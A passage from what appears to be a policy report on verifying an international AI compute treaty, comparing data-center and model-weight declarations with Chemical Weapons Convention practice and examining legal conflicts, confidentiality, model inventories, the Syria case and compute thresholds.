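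Sending the data out of the EU requires a second legal ground, and the GDPR treats international organizations much like foreign countries. The European Commission can decide that an organization protects data adequately, as it first did in July 2025 for the European Patent Organisation. Article 46 also accepts a "legally binding and enforceable instrument between public authorities or bodies". This would suit a regime in which the German National Authority, rather than the provider, files with the international body. Article 49 makes an exception for transfers needed for important reasons of public interest, but EU or national law must recognize the interest. A regulator can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover for an unlawful transfer.

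Under Article 48 of the GDPR, an order from a court or authority outside the EU to disclose personal data is enforceable only if "based on an international agreement". The article refers to authorities of a "third country", so it does not literally cover an international body. It would matter if the US Commerce Department ordered an American parent company to obtain a beneficial owner's name from its Frankfurt subsidiary. Even then, it would not completely bar the transfer, because the other grounds for transfer remain available.

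A declaration that leaves out personal data can still conflict with EU law. Since September 2025 the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to prevent "international and third-country governmental access" to non-personal data held in the EU where this would conflict with EU or national law. The wording is broad enough that it may cover billing records as well as the files customers store. Without an international agreement, a foreign order must meet several conditions, including that it be specific, for example by showing a link to particular suspects. An order to list every large customer each quarter would probably not be specific enough.

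### American law

American law puts tighter limits on what a cloud company may give its own government than on what it may give a foreign one. With some exceptions, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids providers of computing services to the public to "knowingly divulge a record" about a customer "to any governmental entity", which it defines as a federal, state or local agency in the United States. The Act protects the contents of customers' files from disclosure to anyone, but it does not stop a provider from volunteering a billing record to an international body.

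American officials can subpoena a customer's name, address and payment details and the length and type of service. For more detailed records, such as logs of traffic between chips, they generally need a warrant, the customer's consent or a court order based on "specific and articulable facts". The CLOUD Act of 2018 extends these powers to records "within or outside of the United States", so an American order can cover records held in Frankfurt and conflict with Article 48 of the GDPR.

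These powers are designed for investigating particular suspects, so a routine return on every large customer would probably need a new exception from Congress. It could be modeled on the Act's exception for reports of child sexual abuse material. Providers must already make these reports, a duty that Heim and colleagues cite as an existing example of cloud regulation.

A reporting statute would have a good chance of surviving a constitutional challenge. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court rejected banks' objections to a law that made them report large cash transactions. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the court struck down a rule that hotels must show guest registers to the police on demand, because hotels could not seek an independent review first. Congress would be wise to let providers seek such a review before any penalty applies.

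### Chinese law

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organizations and individuals in China to give data stored in the country to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval from the competent authorities. Fines can reach 5 million yuan (about $700,000) in serious cases. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law contains a similar rule for personal information.

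Neither article prevents the provider in Frankfurt from reporting usage, because its records are in Germany. But when it asks who owns the customer's parent company in Shenzhen, the only reliable shareholder records may be in China, and the parent may refuse to send them on the ground that they will end up with a foreign authority. It is unclear whether sending records to a supplier counts as giving them to law enforcement, so the provider can't easily tell whether the parent is being cautious or using the law as an excuse. The provider can then report the owner as unverified or turn the customer away.

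This problem would largely disappear if China joined the treaty. Article 36 requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests in accordance with China's treaties. Under a treaty modeled on the CWC, Chinese companies would report to their own government, as they already do for chemicals. According to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025), China submitted its declarations for 2024 on 12 and 21 March 2025, ahead of the 31 March deadline.

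### Trade secrets and contracts

A customer's name and usage can be trade secrets even when no privacy law protects them. A competitor who learned that the German company had used 8.6 million H100-hours in three months could estimate the size of the model it was training. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive permits disclosure that is "required or allowed by Union or national law", and commercial contracts usually contain a similar exception. Both exceptions cover a declaration that German law requires, but they may not cover an answer to an international body that has no power to compel it. The customer could sue the provider for giving such an answer.

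The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential information "to any extent not authorized by law". Congress would therefore have to authorize the National Authority to forward declarations as well as collect them. The US statute implementing the CWC gives this authorization for chemical declarations, and also exempts the confidential business information in them from freedom-of-information requests.

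### Military and intelligence tenants

If the tenant were a German intelligence agency instead, the law might bar the provider from naming it even to the German National Authority. Under Executive Order 13526, American officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new. A list of every data center where intelligence agencies rent chips would be an obvious candidate for classification.

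EU law could not easily force a member state to disclose such information. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a government withhold information if it considers disclosure "contrary to the essential interests of its security". A government can still agree to disclose more under a separate treaty, and almost all governments have done so for chemicals. The CWC's confidentiality rules apply to "both civil and military activities and facilities", and a state that makes Schedule 1 chemicals to test its gas masks must declare the laboratory. The state may tell inspectors which equipment, documents and areas it considers sensitive and unrelated to their inspection.

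In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that future treaties may have to cover it. They call the conflict between showing compliance and protecting security the central political challenge for some agreements. They recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that checking the infrastructure does not expose the sites.

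For shared data centers, a government could declare how many chips its agencies use without naming the agencies. The chips would still appear in the national total, but nobody outside the government could check how they were used. If 15 percent of a site with 100,000 H100s were labeled "government", those 15,000 chips, running at 40 percent of their rated speed, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six and a half months. A treaty that limited training would need to cap this category or include some way to check how its chips are used.

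### How the OPCW keeps returns secret

The OPCW does not have to satisfy the privacy laws of each of 193 countries, because governments file the declarations and the treaty contains a single set of secrecy rules. The treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows the OPCW to require "only the minimum amount of information and data necessary". Staff must, as far as possible, store the data in a form that does not directly identify the plant, and they may see it only if their work requires it. A government gets at least 30 days' notice before anyone new is cleared to see its confidential information.

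The confidentiality policy that the OPCW (1997) adopted in its first weeks has three levels of classification. The declaring state chooses the level, and no other state may change it. The OPCW gives these criteria and examples in its handbook:

| Level | Effect of a leak | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Harm to a state's or company's interests | Routine confidential letters |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Unpublished production methods, inspection plans |
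| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples, site plans, detailed customer lists with quantities sold |

A state may place its annual declarations at any of the three confidentiality levels. Customer lists are a more useful comparison for the Frankfurt case. The OPCW lists them as an example of its most sensitive category, and they often stay at the plant, where inspectors read them. An AI regime that sent customers' names to an international body every quarter would routinely hand over information that the OPCW usually sees only during an inspection.

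Declarations kept secret from the public may still be shared with other governments. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex, the OPCW routinely provides members' declarations to the other members, which must protect them at the level the declaring state has chosen. The same rule for AI would let the United States and China read each other's declarations. This would help governments check on each other, but confidentiality would depend on the security of every government that received the data. Governments would also have a reason to leave detail out of their declarations.

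The OPCW also restricts how classified declarations are delivered. An accredited diplomat can bring one to its headquarters by appointment, where staff check the diplomat's identity card and sign a receipt. The OPCW does not accept them by ordinary e-mail, post or courier. Governments traditionally used the diplomatic pouch, which can delay declarations and therefore the planning of inspections (OPCW, 2021). In 2014 the OPCW introduced an electronic alternative, the Secure Information Exchange (SIX), but governments have been slow to adopt it. By 21 April 2026, 69 states had registered, and 42 of the 72 annual declarations received for 2025 had come through SIX (OPCW, 2026). The system is voluntary, and any state can go back to its previous method (OPCW, 2025). An AI body that wanted updates within days would probably have to make electronic filing compulsory.

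### Breaches and disputes

The best-documented breach of confidentiality at the OPCW came from inside the organization. In May 2019 a website published an internal assessment of two gas cylinders found after a chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) concluded that two former inspectors had deliberately disclosed confidential information. One had given university professors a USB drive containing Highly Protected documents and images and had exchanged drafts with them through a personal Gmail account. The other had discussed Highly Protected information with staff who had no need to know it. The investigators interviewed 29 people but found too little evidence to establish who had passed the assessment to the website.

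al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026) reports that a tribunal of the International Labour Organisation later awarded one of the two men €20,000 because the OPCW had not followed due process in censuring him. The tribunal did not decide whether his claims about Douma were true.

Outsiders have also tried to break into the OPCW's wireless network. In April 2018, al-bab recounts, four Russian intelligence agents were caught attempting this from a car park beside its headquarters. A day later, Russia's foreign minister read aloud from a confidential laboratory report on the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Britain.

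These incidents concerned investigations with high political stakes, not a chemical company's declaration. A list of who is training the largest AI models might attract the same kind of attention. Classification rules did not stop a trusted employee with a USB drive, so an AI body would be safer if it never held the names.

A company harmed by a leak has few remedies. Under the annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff, although the director-general can discipline them and waive their immunity from prosecution in serious cases. A 20-member Confidentiality Commission considers breaches that involve both a member state and the organization, so a company would need its government to take up the case. The OPCW (2016) reported that the commission had never had a dispute to resolve. Melono (2024), in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*,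 said its members were preparing to practice conciliation and arbitration on a mock case. American firms can also sue the US government for wrongs committed by OPCW inspectors, under the US statute implementing the CWC.

### What each safeguard would cost

A treaty backed by national law would remove most of the legal obstacles without making declarations harder to check. A German statute could supply the legal obligation that the GDPR requires, override the provider's contracts and authorize the National Authority to file declarations abroad. The statute would work even if China stayed out of the treaty, because the provider's records are in Germany, but the ownership papers in Shenzhen might remain out of reach. The other safeguards limit what the international body learns, and each makes some kinds of evasion easier.

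The simplest option, already described for cloud customers, is to give names to the National Authority and only totals to the international body. That body could not detect a customer that used 5 million hours in Germany and 5 million in France, because each country would see an amount below the 7 million-hour threshold. Some governments might also protect a company rather than investigate it.

Replacing customers' names with codes would preserve more information. If the German authority called a customer DE-0417, the international body could follow that customer's usage from one quarter to the next. But one office has to assign the codes, because if each provider invented its own, a customer with two providers would look like two customers. The same would happen to a customer operating in two countries if each country assigned its own codes. Governments could avoid this by deriving codes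 from company registration numbers with a shared secret key, but any official with the key could then compute the codes for the world's registered companies and match them to names in minutes. Codes would also do little to hide a customer whose usage identifies it, such as the only company in Germany renting 50,000 chips.

Replacing beneficial owners' names with codes may ease the privacy problem. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the Single Resolution Board, that coded information about people is not always personal data for a recipient who cannot realistically identify them. An owner's code could therefore be personal data in Berlin but not at the international body.

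Providers could hide exact usage by reporting it in bands, as Schedule 3 chemical declarations already do. The customer's 8.6 million H100-hours might appear as "5 to 10 million". At 40 percent of the chips' rated speed, that range corresponds to 0.7 to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the international body could not tell whether the customer had enough computing time to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Negotiators could avoid this problem by placing band boundaries at legal limits.

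Cryptographic commitments would let a provider fix its answer now and reveal it only if asked. The provider puts the record and a long random number through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint:

commitment = hash(record, random number)

The provider files a fingerprint, which is a hash of the customer record and a random number, and keeps the record and the number. If officials later have grounds for suspicion, the provider gives them both, and they recompute the fingerprint. A match proves that the provider has not changed the record since filing. The random number prevents officials from guessing the customer by hashing a list of likely names.

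An unopened fingerprint gives officials almost nothing to check. They can't add it to other returns or see whether two providers have the same customer. Another kind of commitment does allow addition. Suppose a provider has three customers that used 8.6, 3.0 and 2.4 million hours. In units of 100,000 hours, with public values *g* and *h* and secret random numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, multiplying the three commitments adds up the hours:

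g⁸⁶hᵃ × g³⁰hᵇ × g²⁴hᶜ = g¹⁴⁰hᵃ⁺ᵇ⁺ᶜ

The provider reveals the total of 14.0 million and the sum of the random numbers, which lets officials confirm the total without seeing any customer's share. The provider must also prove that no entry is negative, because otherwise it could use a negative entry to offset a large customer's share.

Neither kind of commitment shows that the record was true when the provider made it. Officials would have to open some commitments at random and compare the records with billing data. If 20 of 1,000 returns were false, opening 100 would have about an 88 percent chance of including at least one false return, but it would also expose the records of at least 80 honest customers. The treaty would have to treat a claim that the random number was lost as a refusal to answer. It would also have to settle who can order an opening, since a veto for the customer's own government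 would make the commitment worthless.

Harack and colleagues propose a data center, jointly checked by rival states, that could run calculations on secret data without revealing that data. If providers sent it their customer lists, it could report only the customers whose combined use exceeded the threshold, which would remove much of the conflict between secrecy and checking. No such data center exists, and Harack and colleagues think states would need about five years of serious effort before they could verify rules on data-center computing.

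## Declaring existing models and where their weights are stored

Declarations of new training runs would miss every model that developers finished before the treaty took effect. Anyone with a copy of such a model's weights could still run it without repeating the training. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP existed by mid-2025. A regime that starts after such models exist would therefore need an opening inventory, a one-time declaration of which models exist and where their weights are stored. Neither EU nor US law requires companies to report where they keep weights.

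An inventory would also prevent owners from excusing an undeclared model by claiming that it predates the limits on training. Suppose a treaty limits training from 1 January 2028, and inspectors find a powerful undeclared model in 2029. The owner could claim to have finished it in 2027, and inspectors could not reliably date the weights. If the treaty also required an inventory of existing models, the owner would have broken the rules either way, by failing to declare the model or by training it after the limit took effect.

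### What the CWC required at the start

The initial declaration that each new CWC member files within 30 days covers weapons as well as industrial sites. Under Article III, a state must declare the chemical weapons it owns and any others on its territory, including another state's. The Verification Annex requires the coordinates of each storage site, a diagram showing the bunkers, and a list of munitions by type, number and chemical fill. Inspectors then check the list on site and can attach seals that show whether anyone has removed anything since.

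States must also declare every factory that has made chemical weapons at any time since 1 January 1946. Members have declared 97 of these factories, according to Scher and colleagues. Inspectors can use what a factory made, and how much it could make, as a rough check on the stock its owner declares.

Past computing capacity would be a much weaker check on a list of models. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 100,000 H100s can perform 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations in two years. A single declared model trained with 10²⁶ operations would account for 4 percent of that. Experiments, smaller models and answering users' questions could account for the rest, but the company would have had no treaty obligation at the time to keep records that prove it.

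### What a model inventory would list

The main AI proposals do not include a form for a model inventory. The table shows what one might contain, using the 500-billion-weight model from the earlier example of a training return.

| Item | Example entry | How inspectors could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Name, version 1.2, finished in May 2027 | Compare its answers with those of the public service |
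| Training computation | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Company records |
| Size | 500 billion weights, 1 terabyte at 16 bits each | Measure the file |
| Fingerprint | A hash of the weights | Recompute the hash |
| Holders | The developer and two cloud partners | Contracts |
| Storage sites | Two data centers and an offline backup | Visits |
| Serving sites | 14 data centers in six countries | Visits to a sample |
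| Cloud partners' copies | Nine of the 14 serving sites | The partners' own returns |
| Access rights | 40 employees can copy the weights | Access records |
| Derived models | Three | Training records |

The training compute figure may be the least reliable entry for older models. A company that trained a model before any law required it to count FLOP may have to estimate the total from the number of weights and training tokens.

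Officials should distinguish between several kinds of "access rights." A customer who sends questions to a model never receives the weights, but an engineer who maintains the servers may be able to copy them. A cloud partner may have a contractual right to keep its copy after the partnership ends, in which case the developer cannot promise to delete every copy of the model.

Cloud partners should file their own declarations, because the developer may not know which of a partner's buildings hold its model on a given day. The CWC requires each state to declare both the chemical weapons it owns and any on its territory, and a similar rule would work well here. The developer's government would declare the model and all its known sites, and each host government would declare the copies on its territory. If the developer's government lists three sites in Japan and Japan lists four, the international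 body can ask about the discrepancy.

### What the law and the proposals cover now

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation includes the model's size, architecture, release date and distribution method, and the computation and time used to train it. This covers much of the top half of the table, but developers do not have to file it as a regular declaration. The Act does not require the documentation to list storage sites. It also exempts open-source models from this duty unless they pose systemic risk.

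The Act also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of the models that pose systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Outsiders could notice from a public list of names that a well-known model was missing, but the list would not show who held copies, and it would leave out models that a developer never placed on the EU market.

A voluntary EU code of practice from July 2025 comes closer to a storage list. To prevent theft, developers that signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to keep a secure internal register of every device and location that holds the unreleased weights of their systemic-risk models. Some of the largest developers should therefore already have most of the information a government would ask for.

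A US rule issued in January 2025 would have required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would not have required anyone to list the copies already abroad. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025, before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, provides for a detailed register of chips but not of models. It treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as "post-training" and prohibits post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models. Companies could keep running their existing models on monitored chips.

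Enforcing these rules requires knowing which models are old, so a list would help. A developer might train the same model in ten runs of 0.9 × 10²³ FLOP each, for a total of 9 × 10²³. Inspectors would see every run, because anything above 10²² FLOP needs their approval, but the text does not specify whether they should add the runs together. If each run started from a listed model and the developer added the resulting model to the list, inspectors could easily track the total.

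The draft is stricter about new models. Its technical body could demand saved copies of a model during and after an approved training run, and could test the result. It would have no such power over a model that nobody trained further after the treaty began. Scher and colleagues concentrate on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem capable enough that merely running them would greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence. If someone had already trained a model that was dangerous to run, they write, governments would also have to control its use. That becomes more likely the longer states wait to agree on a treaty, and an inventory would then matter more.

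An appendix to the draft describes a path to the full treaty that includes something more like an inventory. In the path's second stage, the United States and China would confidentially tell each other every year about their "high-consequence AI systems". They would describe each system's purpose and abilities, the hardware that runs it, and the locations and capacities of data centers, but would not hand over weights or algorithms. Other countries could voluntarily report how many large models they have. Scher and colleagues present this path as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

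### Why no list can be shown to be complete

A bomb is in one place at a time and destroying it leaves one fewer, but a model can be copied without changing the original, and nothing in the file shows that a copy exists. Inspectors who find the declared weights at every declared site confirm that those copies exist but learn nothing about any others. If they watch a company delete a model, they can confirm only that one copy is gone.

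The example model takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Sixteen H100s, which Scher and colleagues priced at about $500,000 in 2025, have enough memory to run it at full precision. At a tenth of their rated speed, they would produce about 1,600 tokens a second, enough for a few dozen users at once. Sixteen H100s are the largest cluster that the draft treaty would leave unregistered. That limit would not stop someone from using a hidden copy of a finished model, but it makes sense for training, since Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

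Serving a model to the public creates copies all the time. At 8 bits per weight, the example model takes up 500 gigabytes and fits in the memory of one eight-chip server, so a company that serves it on 40,000 H100s has 5,000 copies running at once. It may load more in the morning and clear them at night. A count of copies would be out of date within hours, so the declaration should list sites instead, and the company should update it only when it adds or drops a site.

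During training, developers also save many versions of the same model as checkpoints, snapshots of the weights that let them resume after a failure. A developer that saved one every six hours during the 29-day run in the example would have 116. Most are of little interest, but one from the final day may be almost as capable as the finished model. A company could honestly declare the finished model and leave a nearly identical one undeclared on a backup server, so the storage entry should cover every site that holds any checkpoint.

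Fine-tuned versions are even more numerous, because cloud services let customers adapt a model to their own work. A customer who trains the example model on 10 million tokens uses about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If the inventory listed only versions whose extra training took more than 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft treaty begins to monitor training, a customer would have to train on more than 3 billion tokens before a version was listed. This would keep the list short, but it could leave out versions whose safeguards had been removed, since a small amount of fine-tuning can do that without making a model much more capable.

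A list of storage locations cannot cover openly released models, because anyone can download the weights and nobody knows how many people have. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B are both open, and Scher and colleagues estimate that both took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Chinese companies were still publishing the weights of leading models in late 2026. The draft treaty acknowledges that states cannot stop people from using open models, and its rules for them are meant only to prevent large modifications.

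An inventory could still list open models by name, publisher, release date and fingerprint, and leave the storage entries blank. The international body could then download and test these models without the owner's help, unlike closed ones. A company could avoid declaring where its weights are stored by publishing them, but it would be giving the model to its competitors. The greater worry is a company or government that takes an open model, improves it in secret and never releases the result.

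### Fingerprints, secure chips and transfer logs

A developer could file a model's fingerprint, a hash of its weights, on the first day without handing over the weights themselves. Changing even one of the 500 billion weights would produce a completely different fingerprint. An inspector who later visited a storage site could recompute the fingerprint from the file there, which would take about eight minutes at two gigabytes a second. Unlike customer records, weights don't need a random number added before hashing, because nobody could guess a terabyte of numbers.

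The fingerprint's main value is that it prevents a company from declaring an old model that does not exist, secretly training a model a year later and presenting it as the one it declared. If the company has to file a fingerprint with its declaration, the new model's weights will not match.

Fingerprints are much less useful for finding hidden copies. Changing a single weight changes a model's fingerprint but not its behavior. Developers also routinely convert weights from 16 bits to 8, which changes the fingerprint too. A developer would have to file a separate fingerprint for each format it uses, and a file that matched none of them might still be the declared model.

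A matching fingerprint also does not prove that the file is what the company says it is. The company could have hashed an older model, or a terabyte of random numbers. Inspectors could put new questions of their choice to both the declared file and the company's public service, and compare the results. They would have to allow for small differences, because the same model can give slightly different results on different chips. If the model has no public service, they could ask the company to repeat a short part of the original training, from one checkpoint to the next, a method Baker and colleagues consider for checking declared computing. For an old model, the company may no longer have the checkpoints, data or software needed to do this.

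Secure hardware could make stray copies less useful. The developer would encrypt the weights and release the key only to chips that can prove they are running approved software. A thief who copied the encrypted file could not run the model. But this would protect only copies made after the system was in place, and unencrypted copies may already exist. Because the developer controls the key, the system also would not stop it from deceiving inspectors, whether by its own choice or on a government's orders.

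Baker and colleagues found that using the chips' own security features for international checks still "poses unsolved technical problems", partly because one side may have to trust chips that the other side supplied. Some existing chips might need replacing. Baker and colleagues also say that researchers still have to work out how to verify where models and data are located when the operator may be trying to hide this.

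Transfer logs would record the date, size, sender and destination of each transfer of a weights file. A company can make a log hard to alter by including in each entry a cryptographic hash of the previous one, so that deleting an old entry leaves a detectable mismatch. This would not reveal transfers that the company never logged. Outside monitoring of network traffic would help detect those only where traffic is light, because a one-terabyte weights file is small compared with the normal traffic of a large cloud data center.

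Limiting the speed of outgoing connections may work better. If the servers that hold the weights could send out only 10 megabits a second, copying one terabyte would take more than nine days. Answers to users would still get through because they are only text. The limit would slow down a remote hacker, but not an employee who can copy the weights onto a drive.

### The list as a target

A stolen list of the servers that hold a model's weights could be easier to exploit than a stolen copy of the OPCW's list of bunkers, because a thief might be able to copy the weights remotely but would have to get past guards and carry munitions away. The locations of large data centers are often already public, so the sensitive part of the inventory is which building holds which model, especially if the building stores a backup and has few staff and little traffic.

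Adding an inventory to the draft treaty would make this problem worse. The treaty's technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered, so each government would know where the other country's companies keep their best models. The body can also demand copies of newly trained models, which would create another place to steal them from.

National Authorities could keep the site addresses and send the international body only site codes and the number of sites in each country, as with other confidential returns. No return should include details such as network addresses or the places where companies keep their encryption keys. Serving sites are less sensitive than storage sites, because there are many of them and customers often know which regions a model runs in.

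### Syria's opening declaration

Syria's case shows what happens when inspectors cannot confirm an opening inventory. When Syria joined the CWC in 2013, it declared 26 locations linked to chemical weapons. The declared part of the program caused relatively little trouble. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities on Syria's list, and that other states destroyed all the declared chemicals removed from the country in 2014.

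But inspectors kept finding gaps and contradictions. From 2014 onward, they raised 26 issues with the declaration and had resolved seven by May 2026. The other 19 involved large quantities of warfare agents and munitions that Syria may not have declared. The OPCW now has information that more than 100 further locations may have been part of the program, about four times as many as Syria listed.

Pressure did not produce a truthful inventory from Syria. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave the country 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open questions. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the treaty's members suspended several of its rights. Major progress came only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 and the new authorities let inspectors into undeclared sites. In May 2026 a team found dozens of bombs and rockets there.

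Some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, according to UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). By then, the new government had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW was too quick to assign blame, while France's said that the find had only begun to reveal the hidden program. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August. Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026) reports that Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile on 26 November.

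Even a cooperative government finds it hard to complete an inventory that its predecessor falsified. In Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), Lennie Phillips, who led the OPCW's fact-finding team in Syria from 2015 to 2017, said that the new government had inherited no knowledge of Syria's chemical weapons program. He said that any surviving records would probably be incomplete, and would not show what officials had moved in the old regime's last weeks. He also advised being very skeptical of the program's former staff, who had misled inspectors for a decade.

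Evidence can also disappear between its discovery and the inspection. In January 2026 inspectors went to a site near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, but the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them a month earlier and that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them (OPCW, 2026). The inspectors could at least go to the scrapyard, where they saw pieces that may have come from the cylinders. Elsewhere they sampled decaying barrels buried in the ground, and laboratories still found chemical warfare agents in the samples.

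A hidden model would leave much less evidence than hidden bombs. A company can overwrite a drive in hours, and no laboratory could identify the model from what remains. If inspectors could not confirm a list of bombs in 12 years, they should not expect to confirm that a declaration of model files is complete. An AI treaty would be unsafe if it depended on nobody having an undeclared model.

Syria's declaration was still useful because it led to the destruction of the chemicals and factories it listed and committed the government to a specific account that inspectors could contradict. A model inventory could do the same. Most companies would probably declare the models they sell, because thousands of customers and employees know about them, but they might leave out models that only a few people know about.

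People who know about a hidden model may be the best source of information about it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would protect whistleblowers who report false declarations and offer them asylum. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programs need no new technology, but that nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are. A hidden model is of little use until someone runs it. A state would need thousands of chips to run one on a large scale, and inspectors have a better chance of finding the chips than the stored weights.

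Honest companies will make mistakes too. Two years after the deadline, an engineer may find a forgotten checkpoint on an old backup. If the company faces the same penalty as one that hid a model on purpose, it will be tempted to delete the file and say nothing. The treaty should let companies add such finds to their declarations without penalty if they report them promptly and can show that nobody has used the model in the meantime.

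## Where the thresholds would be set and whom they would catch

Declarations of sites, training runs, customers and models all need thresholds, because without them anyone with a gaming computer might have to file. There is no international threshold for AI. The table compares the thresholds in current law with those in the US reporting rule of 2024 and in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

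| Threshold | Where it appears | What applies above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | US reporting rule | Developers report planned runs each quarter | Proposed, never in force |
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s | US reporting rule | Companies report the cluster | Proposed, never in force |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California and New York laws | Developers come under state safety rules | In force; New York from 1 January 2027 |
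| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | Developers notify the Commission and manage systemic risks | In force |
| 10²³ FLOP | EU guidelines | A model that generates text, images or video normally counts as general-purpose | In force, not binding |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Draft treaty | Ban on training new models | Proposed |
| 10²³ FLOP | Draft treaty | Ban on further training of older models | Proposed |
| 10²² FLOP | Draft treaty | Developers need approval before training | Proposed |
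| 16 H100-equivalents | Draft treaty | Chips must be in a declared, monitored facility | Proposed |

The highest training threshold is 10,000 times the lowest, largely because their purposes differ. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues suggest that the EU chose 10²⁵ FLOP to cover the most capable models of the time. Scher and colleagues want to stop training well before it becomes dangerous, so they set the threshold for their ban below the compute that some leading models of 2025 had used. None of these figures has a precise scientific basis. Scher and colleagues call theirs guesses, and *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) describes the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP as arbitrary.

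### How many models, sites and firms

Epoch AI, a research institute, listed 33 models that had probably passed 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. They came from 12 companies, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had made 19 of the 33. Only xAI's Grok-3 and, much less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10²⁶. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models had passed 10²⁵, because developers often publish too little for a good estimate. Even the estimates that Epoch AI labels "likely" can be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

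The best figures for the end of 2026 are projections. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its slow scenario and 80 in its fast one. It assumes that the largest training runs will grow 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold in about 18 months. If the rest of the field grows at the same pace, the number of models above 10²⁵ today should be close to the number above 10²⁶ in 18 months. This method worked for mid-2025, when 33 models were above 10²⁵ and 30 were projected to be above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027. It gives about 100 models above 10²⁵ now.

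| Threshold | Models in mid-2025 | Models at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 50 to 100 | More than 200 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 33 | About 100 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | About 30 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | None known | None known |

The figures in the right-hand column are very rough. Erben and colleagues' forecasts of the number of models above 10²⁵ between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

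Raising the EU's threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶, in mid-2025 would have cut the list from 33 models by 12 companies to two models by two companies. The same change at the end of 2026 would cut it only from about 100 models to about 30, because so many developers have since passed 10²⁶. Lowering the threshold to 10²³ in mid-2025 would have added almost 300 models.

The bottom row may be out of date. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But the largest known data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the capacity of about 700,000 H100s. At 40 percent of its rated speed, it could perform 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, so a developer may have passed 10²⁷ FLOP without announcing it.

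The maximum number of sites that each threshold could catch is easier to calculate than the actual number. When Epoch AI opened its database of frontier data centers, manufacturers had delivered AI chips equivalent to about 15 million H100s. The American rule's cluster threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP/s corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, so at most 150 sites in the world could have reached it. At most 1,500 sites could have held the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. For clusters above the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s, the maximum is almost 900,000. The true numbers must be far lower, since the 13 large American sites in the database averaged the equivalent of about 190,000 H100s each. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in AI computing power at about 3.3-fold a year, which would more than triple these maximums within 12 months.

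Far fewer firms than sites would have to file. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The remaining 4.35 million H100-equivalents were enough for at most 43 other owners to have 100,000 each. However, a list of owners would not show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI* estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic probably to more than 1 million. Both companies rent much of their capacity.

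### One threshold for declaring and another for inspecting

The CWC sets a higher threshold for inspection than for declaration, ten times higher for Schedule 2 chemicals. This gap may be the most useful part of the treaty to copy, because officials can see a site growing before they have to inspect it, and small firms can file declarations without hosting inspectors.

The EU has two thresholds for AI models, but developers whose models fall between them don't have to file regular reports, so the Commission gets no routine warning that a model is approaching the upper threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

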